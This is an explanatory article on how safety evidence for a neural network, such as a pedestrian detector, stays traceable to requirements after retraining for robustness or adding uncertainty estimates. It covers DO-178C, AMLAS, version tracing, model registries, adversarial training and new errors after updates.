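# Keeping safety evidence traceable when a neural network is modified for robustness or uncertainty estimation

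## Safety evidence for neural networks and what it is tied to

Safety evidence is the set of records, such as test reports, proofs and data records, that a developer uses to show that a system is safe enough to use. For a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from numerical weights learned from examples, most of this evidence concerns one particular trained model. Developers often change that model later, for example to make it robust, meaning that it keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs are disturbed, or to make it report how uncertain it is. Part of the old evidence can then concern a model that nobody uses anymore. This matters most in cars, aircraft and medical devices, where an outside assessor must be able to trace the evidence back to the system's requirements.

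Suppose a car's pedestrian detector has passed its safety checks, and its developers hold five reports: an analysis of what happens when the detector misses somebody, an audit of the labels on its training images, a count of missed pedestrians on test images, a computer proof that small changes in brightness do not make it miss the pedestrians in those test images, and a braking trial on a test track. The developers then retrain the detector on noisy and blurred images to make it more reliable in rain or with a dirty lens, and load the new weights into the car. The five reports are still accurate records of past work, but the developers need to check which of them still apply to the retrained detector.

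The *base network* is the trained network as it was when its developers produced the safety evidence. The *modified network* is that network after a change to its weights, architecture, inference procedure (how it computes an output in use) or outputs.

### Requirements, artifacts, traces and safety cases

A *safety requirement* is a testable statement of what a component must or must not do for the whole system to be acceptably safe. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers usually identify hazards, judge their likelihood and consequences, and choose mitigations before writing the requirements. They therefore derive a requirement on a pedestrian detector from the hazard of a collision, without referring to neural networks.

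A *safety artifact* is any recorded item that helps to show that the system meets a safety requirement, such as a dataset record, a test report, a proof or a note of a design decision. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "evidence" for artifacts that come with a checkable statement of fact. For example, a folder of street images is only an artifact until somebody adds a statement that others can check, such as that every visible pedestrian has a box drawn around them.

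A *trace* is a recorded link between two artifacts, for example from a requirement to the test that checks it. It can be as simple as a hand-typed comment above a function, giving the number of the requirement that the function serves, an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). Aravantinos and Diehl see traces as a pragmatic substitute for a full argument, because traces at least make engineers think about why a piece of code is there.

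A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use includes the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system may operate, such as types of road, speeds and weather. Even with good tests, a safety case for daytime motorway driving gives little evidence that the system is safe in a city at night.

### How DO-178C traces ordinary software

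Aviation authorities use the DO-178C standard to certify aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) reports that developers of the most critical software must keep traces in both directions across system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it without further information.

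Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, worked through the scheme for a drone. One of their chains runs as follows:

- System requirement SRATS_003: the system shall detect cooperative traffic (aircraft that transmit their own position) at 20 nautical miles or more.
- High-level requirement HLR_002 assigns the same duty to the software.
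- Low-level requirement LLR_010: the traffic detection function shall validate that the detection range is at least 20 nautical miles.
- Functions in the C source code implement the low-level requirements, and test cases exercise them.

A tool stores the links, so a reviewer can trace the 20-mile figure to code, or trace a function back to why it exists. The team ran 44 test cases and all passed, but it did not complete the integration phase, in which the pieces run together.

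Tracing in each direction catches a different mistake. A requirement with no code beneath it often means somebody forgot to implement it. If code has no requirement above it, it may be superfluous or do something nobody asked for, and DO-178C assessors record it as a defect even if it works. The links also help with repairs. A formal check of the drone's requirements found a case in which the system recognized a collision threat but did not begin a maneuver. Zrelli and colleagues located the gap in two high-level requirements, rewrote both, added two more specific ones, and put new low-level requirements under those.

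Complete trace links don't guarantee that requirements are consistent. In the same project, LLR_002 has the software accept detection ranges only between 0.2 and 3,000 meters, while another fully traced entry gives 20 nautical miles, or about 37,000 meters. The two entries conflict unless they refer to different quantities.

A neural network can still have a high-level requirement, such as that the detector shall recognize pedestrians, but nobody can refine it into low-level requirements, so the traceability chain breaks in the middle. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could split the task into steps precise enough to program, they would program them, and that they turn to a network because such attempts have failed. The problem therefore comes more from the kind of function people choose networks for than from the networks themselves. Training produces a set of values in memory,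 and an assessor cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. Without low-level requirements there are no tests of them, and the remaining tests no longer reach 100%, since nobody expects a perception network to be perfect.

In practice, the training examples serve as the specification. The National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. How much this matters depends on the kind of input. According to Agogino and colleagues, engineers can readily trace data to the operating conditions when the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as airspeed, altitude and air temperature, but not when they are images. Aravantinos and Diehl proposed artifacts to replace the missing levels, and aviation bodies are drafting separate guidance for machine learning.

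### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, is one way to rebuild a path from requirements to evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template for one part of the safety case.

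| Stage | What the developers settle | Main artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What the component must do, in which system and surroundings | Descriptions of system, environment and component; safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | How to express these so that they can test a model against them | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | Which examples the model needs | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification datasets; data generation log; data validation results |
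| 4. Model learning | Which model to build and select | Model development log; the model; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Whether the model meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | Verification results, including proofs where feasible; justification of the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | Whether it still does so inside the real system | Log of deployment assumptions; platform validation report; integration test plan and results |

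Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector of stop signs. Stage 1 yields three requirements. SR1 requires the detector to find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 meters. SR2 limits the probability of reporting a nonexistent sign to less than 1% per frame, and SR3 limits the error in position to 1.2 meters. Stage 2 translates these into requirements on mean average precision, a score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. MLR1 sets a minimum score of 0.90, and MLR2 requires the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

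The data requirements follow from the machine learning requirements. For instance, MLR2 leads to DR5, which calls for samples of every viable combination of those conditions. In the example, the images contain too little heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images of it. The images also come from Germany, and DR2 admits only signs found on UK roads, so the other signs have to be removed. At stage 5, tests on a separate set of difficult images, with fog among the worst conditions, show how far the score falls as visibility drops. An assessor can trace a fog test back through MLR2 and MLR1 to the requirement that the car stop at the sign.

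The weakest step on this path is from SR1, SR2 and SR3 to MLR1. Somebody must show that an average of 0.90 meets three separate limits, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among their open questions. This step matters even more after a change to the network, because a retrained detector can keep or raise its average while missing signs that the old one found. A *new error* is an input that the base network handled correctly and the modified network gets wrong, and an average does not show how many there are. Under *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, a better average benchmark score is therefore not sufficient reason to deploy an update.

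AMLAS contains one small change of this kind. The computer in the car needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights at lower precision, so the deployed network differs slightly from the one that passed stage 5. The developers rerun the verification on the car's hardware. Stage 6 applies to later updates as well as to the first release.

### Sorting evidence by what it depends on

To identify evidence that a change has made outdated, engineers need to know what each item was based on. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) proposed recording this in the safety case. Each item would list the artifacts used to produce it, with their version numbers, so that a program could find items that rest on an old version. Their example is a system that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles, which also lose power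 for steering and brakes when the tank is empty. If engineers merged two of the system's software threads, the architecture document would move to version 1.1. The program would then flag an earlier analysis, which had shown the software free of a certain kind of endless loop, because that analysis used the previous version. The flag marks the analysis as suspect, but repeating it may well give the same result. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not yet built or tested the checks.

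Applied to a neural network, the same idea gives six groups.

| What the evidence depends on | Examples | After a change to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and hazard analysis | Hazard list, safety requirements, operational design domain | Usually holds; needs another look if the network gains an output or fails in a new way |
| Data | Label audits, records of which conditions the images cover | Holds for the same data; new training data need records of their own |
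| Training process | Development log, training settings, reasons for choosing a model | Lapses on retraining |
| Exact weights | Proofs computed from the weights | Lapses when the weights change, until somebody repeats or extends the proof |
| Input-output function | Test results, error rates | Lapses unless the outputs stay the same |
| Surrounding system | Braking trials, timing tests, fallback behavior | Holds only if outputs, errors and running time stay within what the other components assume |

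The fourth and fifth groups are similar, but a change to the network can affect one without affecting the other. Agogino and colleagues mention that engineers may remove unused nodes from a network before they install it on an aircraft computer. If the removed nodes contributed nothing, every output stays the same and the old test results still apply. However, a proof by *formal verification*, which shows by computer that a network satisfies a property for every input in a defined region, was computed from the old weights. Applying it to the new network requires an additional argument that the two networks are equivalent. Conversely, a new inference procedure can change the outputs without changing any weights. Retraining normally affects both groups. Agogino and colleagues treat a network retrained on data from service as a new model that replaces the old one.

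A verification set can become weaker evidence even when its image files and labels have not changed. AMLAS requires that the people who build the model do not work with this set. If they retrain the network because it failed on some of these images, the images have helped to shape the modified network, and a good score on them the second time is weaker evidence than the first.

The hazard analysis may also need revision. Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use of a system supporting prostate cancer diagnosis exposed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly classify a tissue sample as cancerous but mark too little of it on the map shown to the clinician. The developers therefore returned to stage 1. Modifying a network to produce a new output, such as an uncertainty score, could leave similar gaps in the hazard analysis, because people or software will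 act on the score and it can be wrong.

The effect of an update on the surrounding system depends largely on the interface. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local reassessment if it preserves the component's interface contract, the agreed terms on which it exchanges information with other components, while a changed interface can invalidate several claims further downstream. It leaves the rules for telling these cases apart to future research. The contract would have to cover the timing of errors as well as the output format. Braking software may tolerate a detector that misses a pedestrian for a single frame, but a retrained detector with the same overall miss rate could miss the pedestrian for several frames in a row, which would delay braking.

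In the file on the pedestrian detector, the hazard analysis still applies. So does the label audit for the original images, but the blurred copies need a separate check because heavy blur can erase a distant pedestrian whose label remains. The count of missed pedestrians and the brightness proof both describe the base network, so the developers must redo them or justify their reuse. The braking trial's measurements of stopping distance still hold, but its finding that the car stopped for a pedestrian relied on the old detector.

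This kind of sorting is the core of a *change impact analysis*, a recorded judgment of which requirements, evidence and arguments a change affects. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for this analysis after every safety-relevant change, including fine-tuning. It also calls for targeted tests after minor changes and possibly a new evaluation of the whole system when core behavior changes. Auditors also need to see which version each result belongs to, so *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires timestamps on evidence and automated traces to earlier versions.

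### Two ways to add robustness or uncertainty estimates

Developers can change the network or add separate components around it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a research review, lists several techniques that change the usual training procedure. Some add a penalty for errors on inputs deliberately distorted to mislead the network. Others aim to produce an *uncertainty estimate*, a number or set given with a prediction that indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong. One of these, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Developers can instead leave the network unchanged and add a *wrapper*, which computes an uncertainty estimate for the network's output, or a *supervisor*, which rejects inputs or outputs that the network should not be trusted with. A supervisor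 might, for example, stop an image unlike anything in the training data before it reaches the detector. In aircraft designs that Agogino and colleagues describe, monitors of this sort can hand control to a simpler backup function. Developers can also do both, for example by retraining a detector and placing a supervisor in front of it.

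## The 2018 fortiss proposal for tracing a network to its requirements

A trace from a safety requirement has to end somewhere in the finished software. In a position paper in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Borg, Englund and Durán named three possible endpoints for a neural network: a "safety cage" around the network, a human-readable model of it, or the examples used to train and test it. Aravantinos and Diehl, of the Munich research institute fortiss, relied on the training examples and added a record of the engineers' decisions. Their 2018 proposal lists what developers should deliver but does not prescribe how they work. A team could write all the traces at the end of a project, though Aravantinos and Diehl advise against it.

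### Replacements for low-level requirements and code

Programmers write ordinary code from its low-level requirements and software architecture, so Aravantinos and Diehl looked for whatever gives a training program enough information to produce a network. They arrived at these substitutions:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| System requirements and high-level requirements | Unchanged |
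| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Inference architecture, which engineers write, and weight values, which training generates |
| High-level tests | Validation and test datasets |
| Low-level tests | None |
| Executable code | Unchanged |

"Learning configuration" is the proposal's own term for everything else that affects training, including the loss function (the formula that scores how wrong an output is), the learning rate, the random seeds and the versions of software and hardware. In practice, the dataset, architecture and configuration don't completely determine the trained network, though ideally they would. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights,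 because small differences in the order of calculations and in rounding build up over millions of steps. An auditor therefore cannot check the record by retraining the network and comparing weights, and nobody can reconstruct a lost record.

The substitutions also help identify what a modification changes. Retraining for robustness changes the training dataset or the learning configuration, and therefore the weights. Adding an uncertainty output usually changes the inference architecture and sometimes the weights.

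Some links are simple to record, such as the link from the weights to the version of the dataset they were trained on, though Aravantinos and Diehl note that developers easily lose track of it. Two others need new artifacts: the link from the requirements to the dataset, and the link from a set of weights to the reasons for choosing it.

### The domain coverage model

Aravantinos and Diehl use the example requirement "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". If the function is only for cities, every image in the dataset shows a city and traces to this requirement. The tracing is complete, but it doesn't show why any particular image was included. They therefore place a *domain coverage model* between the requirement and the dataset. It divides the urban domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to the part it shows, and each part traces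 to the requirement. The model may also need to cover labels. In a pedestrian dataset, for instance, it should include the positions where pedestrians can appear.

If a part has no images, the data has a gap. Drawing up the parts can also bring out disagreements about the requirement, such as whether a highway inside the city limits counts as urban. It is harder to decide how detailed the parts should be. A part is too broad to justify any of its images if too many trace to it, but developers will never find images for every part if the parts are too narrow. Aravantinos and Diehl do not define "too many" or "too few", and they accept that engineers may have to adjust the parts after seeing the data.

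Developers who retrain a detector on noisy images can keep these traces, as they can other data records, and extend them to cover rain and dirty lenses. But the traces cover only the training examples, and a network trained on thousands of examples of roundabouts can still miss pedestrians there.

### Trial-and-error traces

Aravantinos and Diehl trace engineers' decisions rather than individual weights. They reject the idea of linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, which training software could in principle do automatically, because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron and a reviewer would learn nothing from the trace. People can at least explain the engineers' decisions. However, engineers mostly arrive at an architecture or a learning configuration by trial and error, so often the only justification they can give for a version is that it did better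 than the one before.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developers declare one metric for the quality of the network. It should suit the function: it may, for example, tolerate mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not a pedestrian for a car.
2. They keep every version of the network and link each one to its predecessor.
3. They link each metric value to the weights and inference architecture that produced it.
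4. They link each new version to its predecessor's metric value, so that a reviewer can check that the new value is better.

If the developers change the metric during the project, they must check the whole chain again. Ordinary version control already stores old versions, so their main extra task is to justify each new one.

### Three versions of a pedestrian detector

The figures in this example are invented. A detector must find at least 95% of pedestrians in clear images (requirement R1) and at least 90% in images blurred by rain or a dirty lens (R2). The base network does not meet R2, so the developers retrain it on noisy images to produce version 2. They then add an uncertainty score to each detection to produce version 3. Their declared metric is the share of all pedestrians in the validation set that the network finds. The set has 8,000 pedestrians in clear images and 2,000 in blurred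 ones.

| Version | Found in clear images | Found in blurred images | Declared metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: base network | 7,760 (97.0%) | 1,500 (75.0%) | 92.6% |
| 2: retrained on noisy images | 7,560 (94.5%) | 1,840 (92.0%) | 94.0% |
| 3: uncertainty score added, counting every detection | 7,570 (94.6%) | 1,840 (92.0%) | 94.1% |
| 3: uncertainty score added, counting only confident detections | 7,410 (92.6%) | 1,670 (83.5%) | 90.8% |

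Version 2 passes the trial-and-error check because it scores 94.0%, up from 92.6% for version 1. However, it finds 200 fewer pedestrians in clear images and no longer meets R1. The metric still rises because version 2 finds 340 more in blurred images. Version 2 misses at least 200 pedestrians that version 1 found. The number could be much higher, because newly found pedestrians offset newly missed ones in the totals. The mix of validation images also affects which version scores higher. If only a tenth of the pedestrians were in blurred images, version 1 would score 94.8% and version 2 just under 94.3%, so the same retraining would fail the check.

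For version 3, the developers must first decide whether a highly uncertain detection counts as finding the pedestrian. Under one rule, version 3 is slightly better than version 2, and under the other it is worse than both earlier versions. Neither figure measures the quality of the uncertainty scores, which were the purpose of the change. The developers could declare a new metric for the scores, but they would then have to check the whole chain again, and versions 1 and 2 have no uncertainty scores to check. A practical alternative is to keep the old metric for the detections and start a second chain for the scores, starting with version 3, although this departs from the rule of a single metric.

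The change could also be missing from the record. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that an on/off flag in the code usually switches a network from training to use, and they see no need for separate artifacts. If the developers get the uncertainty score by leaving dropout on during use, that flag may be the main difference between versions 2 and 3.

### Admitted limits and reviewers' objections

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers can get around the scheme by delivering only their last version and claiming it was their first attempt. They considered requiring every chain to start from a catalog of approved simple networks and limiting each step to, say, one added layer. But some networks perform well only once they have many layers, so strict limits could rule out useful designs.

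Another remedy is to keep the record outside the developers' control. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, built such a system for AI agents that run training experiments. A program that the agents do not control checks whether each trial beat the current best and writes a permanent entry for every trial, including crashes. For comparison, Wong ran a loop that logged only successful trials, and 43 of its 50 trials left no entry. Wong chose the two tasks to cover different failure rates, and all 30 trials failed on one of them, so this rate is not typical. Developers could still run trials outside such a system.

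The proposal assumes a fixed dataset, which Aravantinos and Diehl concede is unrealistic for autonomous driving, where developers collect data continuously. Retraining for robustness can also change the dataset. If the training program generates noise as it runs, developers can record the noise settings in the learning configuration. If they add new photographs, they need to explain what each one contributes, and Aravantinos and Diehl leave open how to do that.

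They also assume that a network has the same types of input and output in training and in use. Some developers start from a network trained for another task and remove its last layers, and they cannot evaluate those earlier steps with a metric for the final task. A full version history may also reveal a supplier's trade secrets to the car or aircraft manufacturer.

SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the three anonymous reviews in an appendix. One reviewer found the restrictions severe but the ideas worth discussing. Another praised the link between versions and metric values, but objected that the domain coverage model "does not give any confidence" that the trained network will meet its requirements. The third thought the model closely resembled existing descriptions of operating conditions, and complained that the paper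 had many "shoulds" but no concrete metric or evaluation. That complaint is fair, since the paper does not report testing the scheme on a real network.

### Whether a better version meets a safety requirement

The trial-and-error check compares two versions of a network, while a safety requirement sets a level that the network must reach. A series of versions that improves at every step from 60% to 80% passes each check but fails a requirement of 95%. The check would also reject a smaller, faster network that drops from 97% to 96%, even though it meets the requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl describe engineers as iterating until they reach their "targeted objectives", but the trace only compares each version with its predecessor.

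The improvement may also be due to chance. In one of Wong's campaigns, the system ran 20 trials on a classifier of signals from a scientific detector and kept four changes, each of which beat the best version so far. The score rose from 0.7747 to 0.7827, where 1 is perfect. But five runs of the baseline with different random seeds averaged 0.785, so the four improvements together were no larger than the effect of changing the seed.

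Trying more versions on the same validation set also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore reserve a separate test set to use once, after the last iteration, so a later modification needs new test data.

Improvement over the previous version is therefore weak evidence that a network meets a safety requirement. The trace would be more useful if each entry also gave a pass mark for every requirement, results for each operating condition, a list of new errors and the spread of results across several training runs. In the detector example, a pass mark for R1 would have been enough to reject version 2.

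### What model registries and lineage tools record

Much of the version history that Aravantinos and Diehl asked for is now routine. A *model registry* is a database of trained models and their versions, and *lineage* is the record of the data, code and earlier models used to produce each one. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) call such tools crucial for traceability in certification.

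MLflow, an open-source tracking tool, has a registry that automatically numbers each new version of a model and links it to the training run that produced it. *Addressing Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that MLflow also has functions that log common settings and results, such as the training loss. In MLflow 3, a single identifier ties a saved model to its parameters, metrics and datasets, according to Databricks' *Track and compare models using MLflow Logged Models*. Developers can also store a signature describing the model's inputs and outputs. If version 3 of the pedestrian detector returned its uncertainty score as an extra output, the signature would show the change.

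Dataset records vary more between tools. MLflow computes a fingerprint of a dataset when developers log it, but for large evaluation sets it uses only a sample of the rows, so it could miss a change in the rest. SageMaker, Amazon's service for training models, automatically records where the training data are stored. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon SageMaker AI–Created Tracking Entities*, this record uses the storage address rather than a hash of each file, so it would not change if somebody replaced the images at that address. DVC, a version-control tool for data, is stricter because each saved version identifies the exact bytes of every input, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

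Other steps can go unrecorded. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) notes that common trackers are not built to capture preprocessing steps. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a network converted to lower numerical precision often keeps its old name, although its outputs can differ. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a trend in which some newer systems use cryptographic hashes to expose later edits to a record. However, these hashes do not reveal versions that were never logged.

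The tools still lack the links needed for the justification. MLflow numbers versions in the order they are registered, so a version number may not show which network the developers started from. MLflow's description of its registry mentions no required comparison with the previous version and no link to a safety requirement. Developers can attach a tag such as "PASSED", but they decide what it means. A domain coverage model would also need a record for every training image, and *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that existing systems do not provide complete traceability at that level.

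VNVSPEC, an open-source tool, supplies part of the missing link to requirements. In *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical service that must not return a diagnosis when the image quality is outside the operational design domain. The service's developers derive a narrower requirement, which the service passes only if it abstains on every blurred test image. They mark the test that checks this requirement, and the tool stores the result as pass, fail or inconclusive.

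Developers must still write the link between the two requirements by hand. For PyTorch models, they must also supply their own rule for what counts as a pass, because the default records a pass without checking the criteria. Arief and colleagues have tried the tool only on its own 36 requirements and on synthetic specifications.

Unlike the older tool Doorstop, VNVSPEC does not flag a link as suspect when the linked item changes. Its evidence also never expires. A braking trial done with the base detector could therefore still count as a pass after the developers install the retrained one.

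## Retraining or smoothing an image classifier for robustness

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist or empty road. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make it choose the wrong class. An *adversarial example* is an image deliberately altered to cause such an error. To make a classifier more resistant, developers can retrain it on adversarial examples, which changes its weights. They can also *smooth* it by running it on many noisy copies of each image and taking the most frequent answer. Both methods can also change its answers on ordinary images.

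Deliberate attacks are mainly a security problem. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) note in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that engineering guidelines separate them from safety hazards such as natural disturbances. Retraining or smoothing a classifier to resist attacks still matters for safety, because a classifier that resists the worst change within a given limit also resists every accidental change within that limit. However, rain on a lens or heavy blur usually changes an image by much more than the limit.

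### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the most harmful version of each image within a set limit. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, write the objective as:

min over f of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the network, x an image, y its correct class and L the loss. The disturbance δ can be anything up to the size limit ε, and E is the average over images. The inner "max" finds the disturbance that raises the loss most, and the outer "min" finds the network with the lowest loss under those disturbances. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, which lets each color value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

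Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, set out the training loop, which has three steps for each image:

1. An attack algorithm searches for the disturbance that raises the loss most.
2. The training program calculates how the loss on the disturbed image would change if each weight changed slightly.
3. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

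The loop repeats over the whole training set, usually many times. An exact search in step 1 would take too long, so developers use an approximate attack. The recorded learning configuration should therefore include the type of attack and the size limit.

The output depends on weights in every layer, so step 2 generally changes weights throughout the network. After thousands of training steps, an engineer cannot identify one group of weights that provides the robustness and another that is unchanged. Developers can freeze some layers, but every output still depends on the layers that changed.

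### Effects on accuracy, classes and confidence

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on undisturbed images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture:

| Images and limit on the disturbance | Robust models | Average difference in accuracy | Range |
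|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per color value | 41 | −7.9 points | −15.8 to −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points | −7.0 to −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per color value | 10 | −14.0 points | −21.5 to −6.9 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 per color value | 30 | −8.5 points | −20.5 to +0.4 |

The models date from 2018 to 2024, and newer ones tend to lose less accuracy. The comparison is also indirect, because the ordinary accuracies come from other publications and the training recipes may differ.

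*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compared 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models with their ordinary counterparts. The adversarially trained models had lower average accuracy (74% versus 82%), but they kept 52% of it under attack, while the ordinary models kept 12%. They did no better on everyday corruptions such as JPEG compression and changes in contrast, where they kept 62% of their accuracy and the ordinary models kept 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team that wants a pedestrian classifier to cope with rain therefore cannot rely on adversarial training alone and needs to test the classifier on rainy images.

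One explanation for the loss, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits to Ilyas and colleagues, is that some image features predict the class well but change under tiny disturbances, so a robust network can't rely on them. Raising the limit during training can also lower accuracy on undisturbed images more than it raises accuracy under attack. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a stronger attack during training cut accuracy on undisturbed images from 82.1% to 77.6%, but raised accuracy under a standard set of attacks only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

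Hesse and colleagues also found that, across their full set of 326 models, more accurate models tend to be more robust. This does not contradict the losses, because the models differ in size, architecture and training data. For a safety case, the relevant comparison is between a base network and its modified version.

The losses also fall unevenly across classes. Xu and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 in both ways and measured the error on undisturbed images:

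| Class | Error after ordinary training | Error after adversarial training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 points |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 points |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 points |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 points |

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of two classes, one compact and one spread out. An ordinary classifier already makes more errors on the spread-out class. A robust classifier must also allow for disturbances that push each point toward the other class, which has the same effect as moving the two classes closer together. The best boundary then shifts toward the spread-out class, which increases errors on that class and reduces errors on the compact one.

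Later work supports the pattern, though the size of the effect varies. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports larger differences between classes in adversarially trained ImageNet models. Among the 11 models of Hesse and colleagues, a score for balance between classes fell only from 0.80 to 0.78. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined each class's robustness instead of its ordinary accuracy. Cats were the least robust class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models, and the models with the highest average robustness tended to have the widest gaps between classes. Some training methods narrow these gaps. The method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) improves accuracy under attack for cats and deer but slightly lowers it for some of the stronger classes.

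This pattern can violate a safety requirement if the weak class is "pedestrian" rather than "cat". A classifier allowed at most 15% errors on that class would pass at 11.3% and fail at 34.8%, even if its average error over all classes stayed within a separate limit. Developers therefore need to repeat every per-class test.

Robust training can also affect *calibration*, which is how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The evidence is mixed on whether robust training improves or worsens calibration. Hesse and colleagues measured a slightly larger calibration error after adversarial training (0.0068 versus 0.0056), but the statistical support was weak. An earlier study of one family of networks had found an improvement. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty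 Attacks* (2024) examined 23 adversarially trained models and found that they tend to be under-confident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence suggests.

Under-confidence can matter even when the classifier's answers are correct. Suppose the braking software reacts only when the classifier is at least 80% confident that it has found a pedestrian. If retraining lowers the confidence on some images from 85% to 75%, the car no longer brakes in those cases, even though an accuracy test still counts the answers as correct.

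### How many errors are new

Suppose a base network errs on 5% of 10,000 test images and the modified network on 4%. The modified network makes 100 fewer errors, but the number of new errors depends on how many images both networks get wrong:

| Images that both get wrong | New errors | Old errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 300 |
| 0 | 400 | 500 |

All three rows have the same averages. In the last row, every error of the modified network is new, so it can make new errors on up to 4% of all images even though its average accuracy improved. If the two networks made mistakes independently, the expected share of images with new errors would be 95% × 4% = 3.8%.

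When the error rate rises, the share of test images that are new errors is at least as large as the increase. Hesse and colleagues measured an average accuracy loss of 8 points after adversarial training, so on average at least 8% of the test images were new errors. For cats in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the minimum is 23.5%. The true figures are higher if adversarial training also fixed some old errors.

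Researchers usually call new errors "negative flips". In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured them on ImageNet and found that retraining a network is enough to produce many. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights were both 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each network was right on about half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause new errors on about 5.2% of all the images.

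Angioni and colleagues simulated updates between seven published CIFAR-10 models that were already robust. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured how adding new classes affects the original ones. The table shows results without any special treatment.

| Update | Error before | Error after | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture trained again, ImageNet (Yan and colleagues) | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
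| Larger architecture, ImageNet (Yan and colleagues) | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| One robust model replaces another, CIFAR-10, highest of ten updates (Angioni and colleagues) | 13.0% | 12.9% | 4.1% |
| One robust model replaces another, CIFAR-10, lowest of ten updates (Angioni and colleagues) | 14.7% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| More classes, ImageNet, original classes only (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.6% | 28.4% | 9.2% |

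*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests dividing the number of new errors by the new model's total errors. In the third row of the table, nearly a third of the new model's errors are new, although its error rate is almost the same as the old model's. None of these updates replaces an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, so the minimum figures above are the best available guide to that change.

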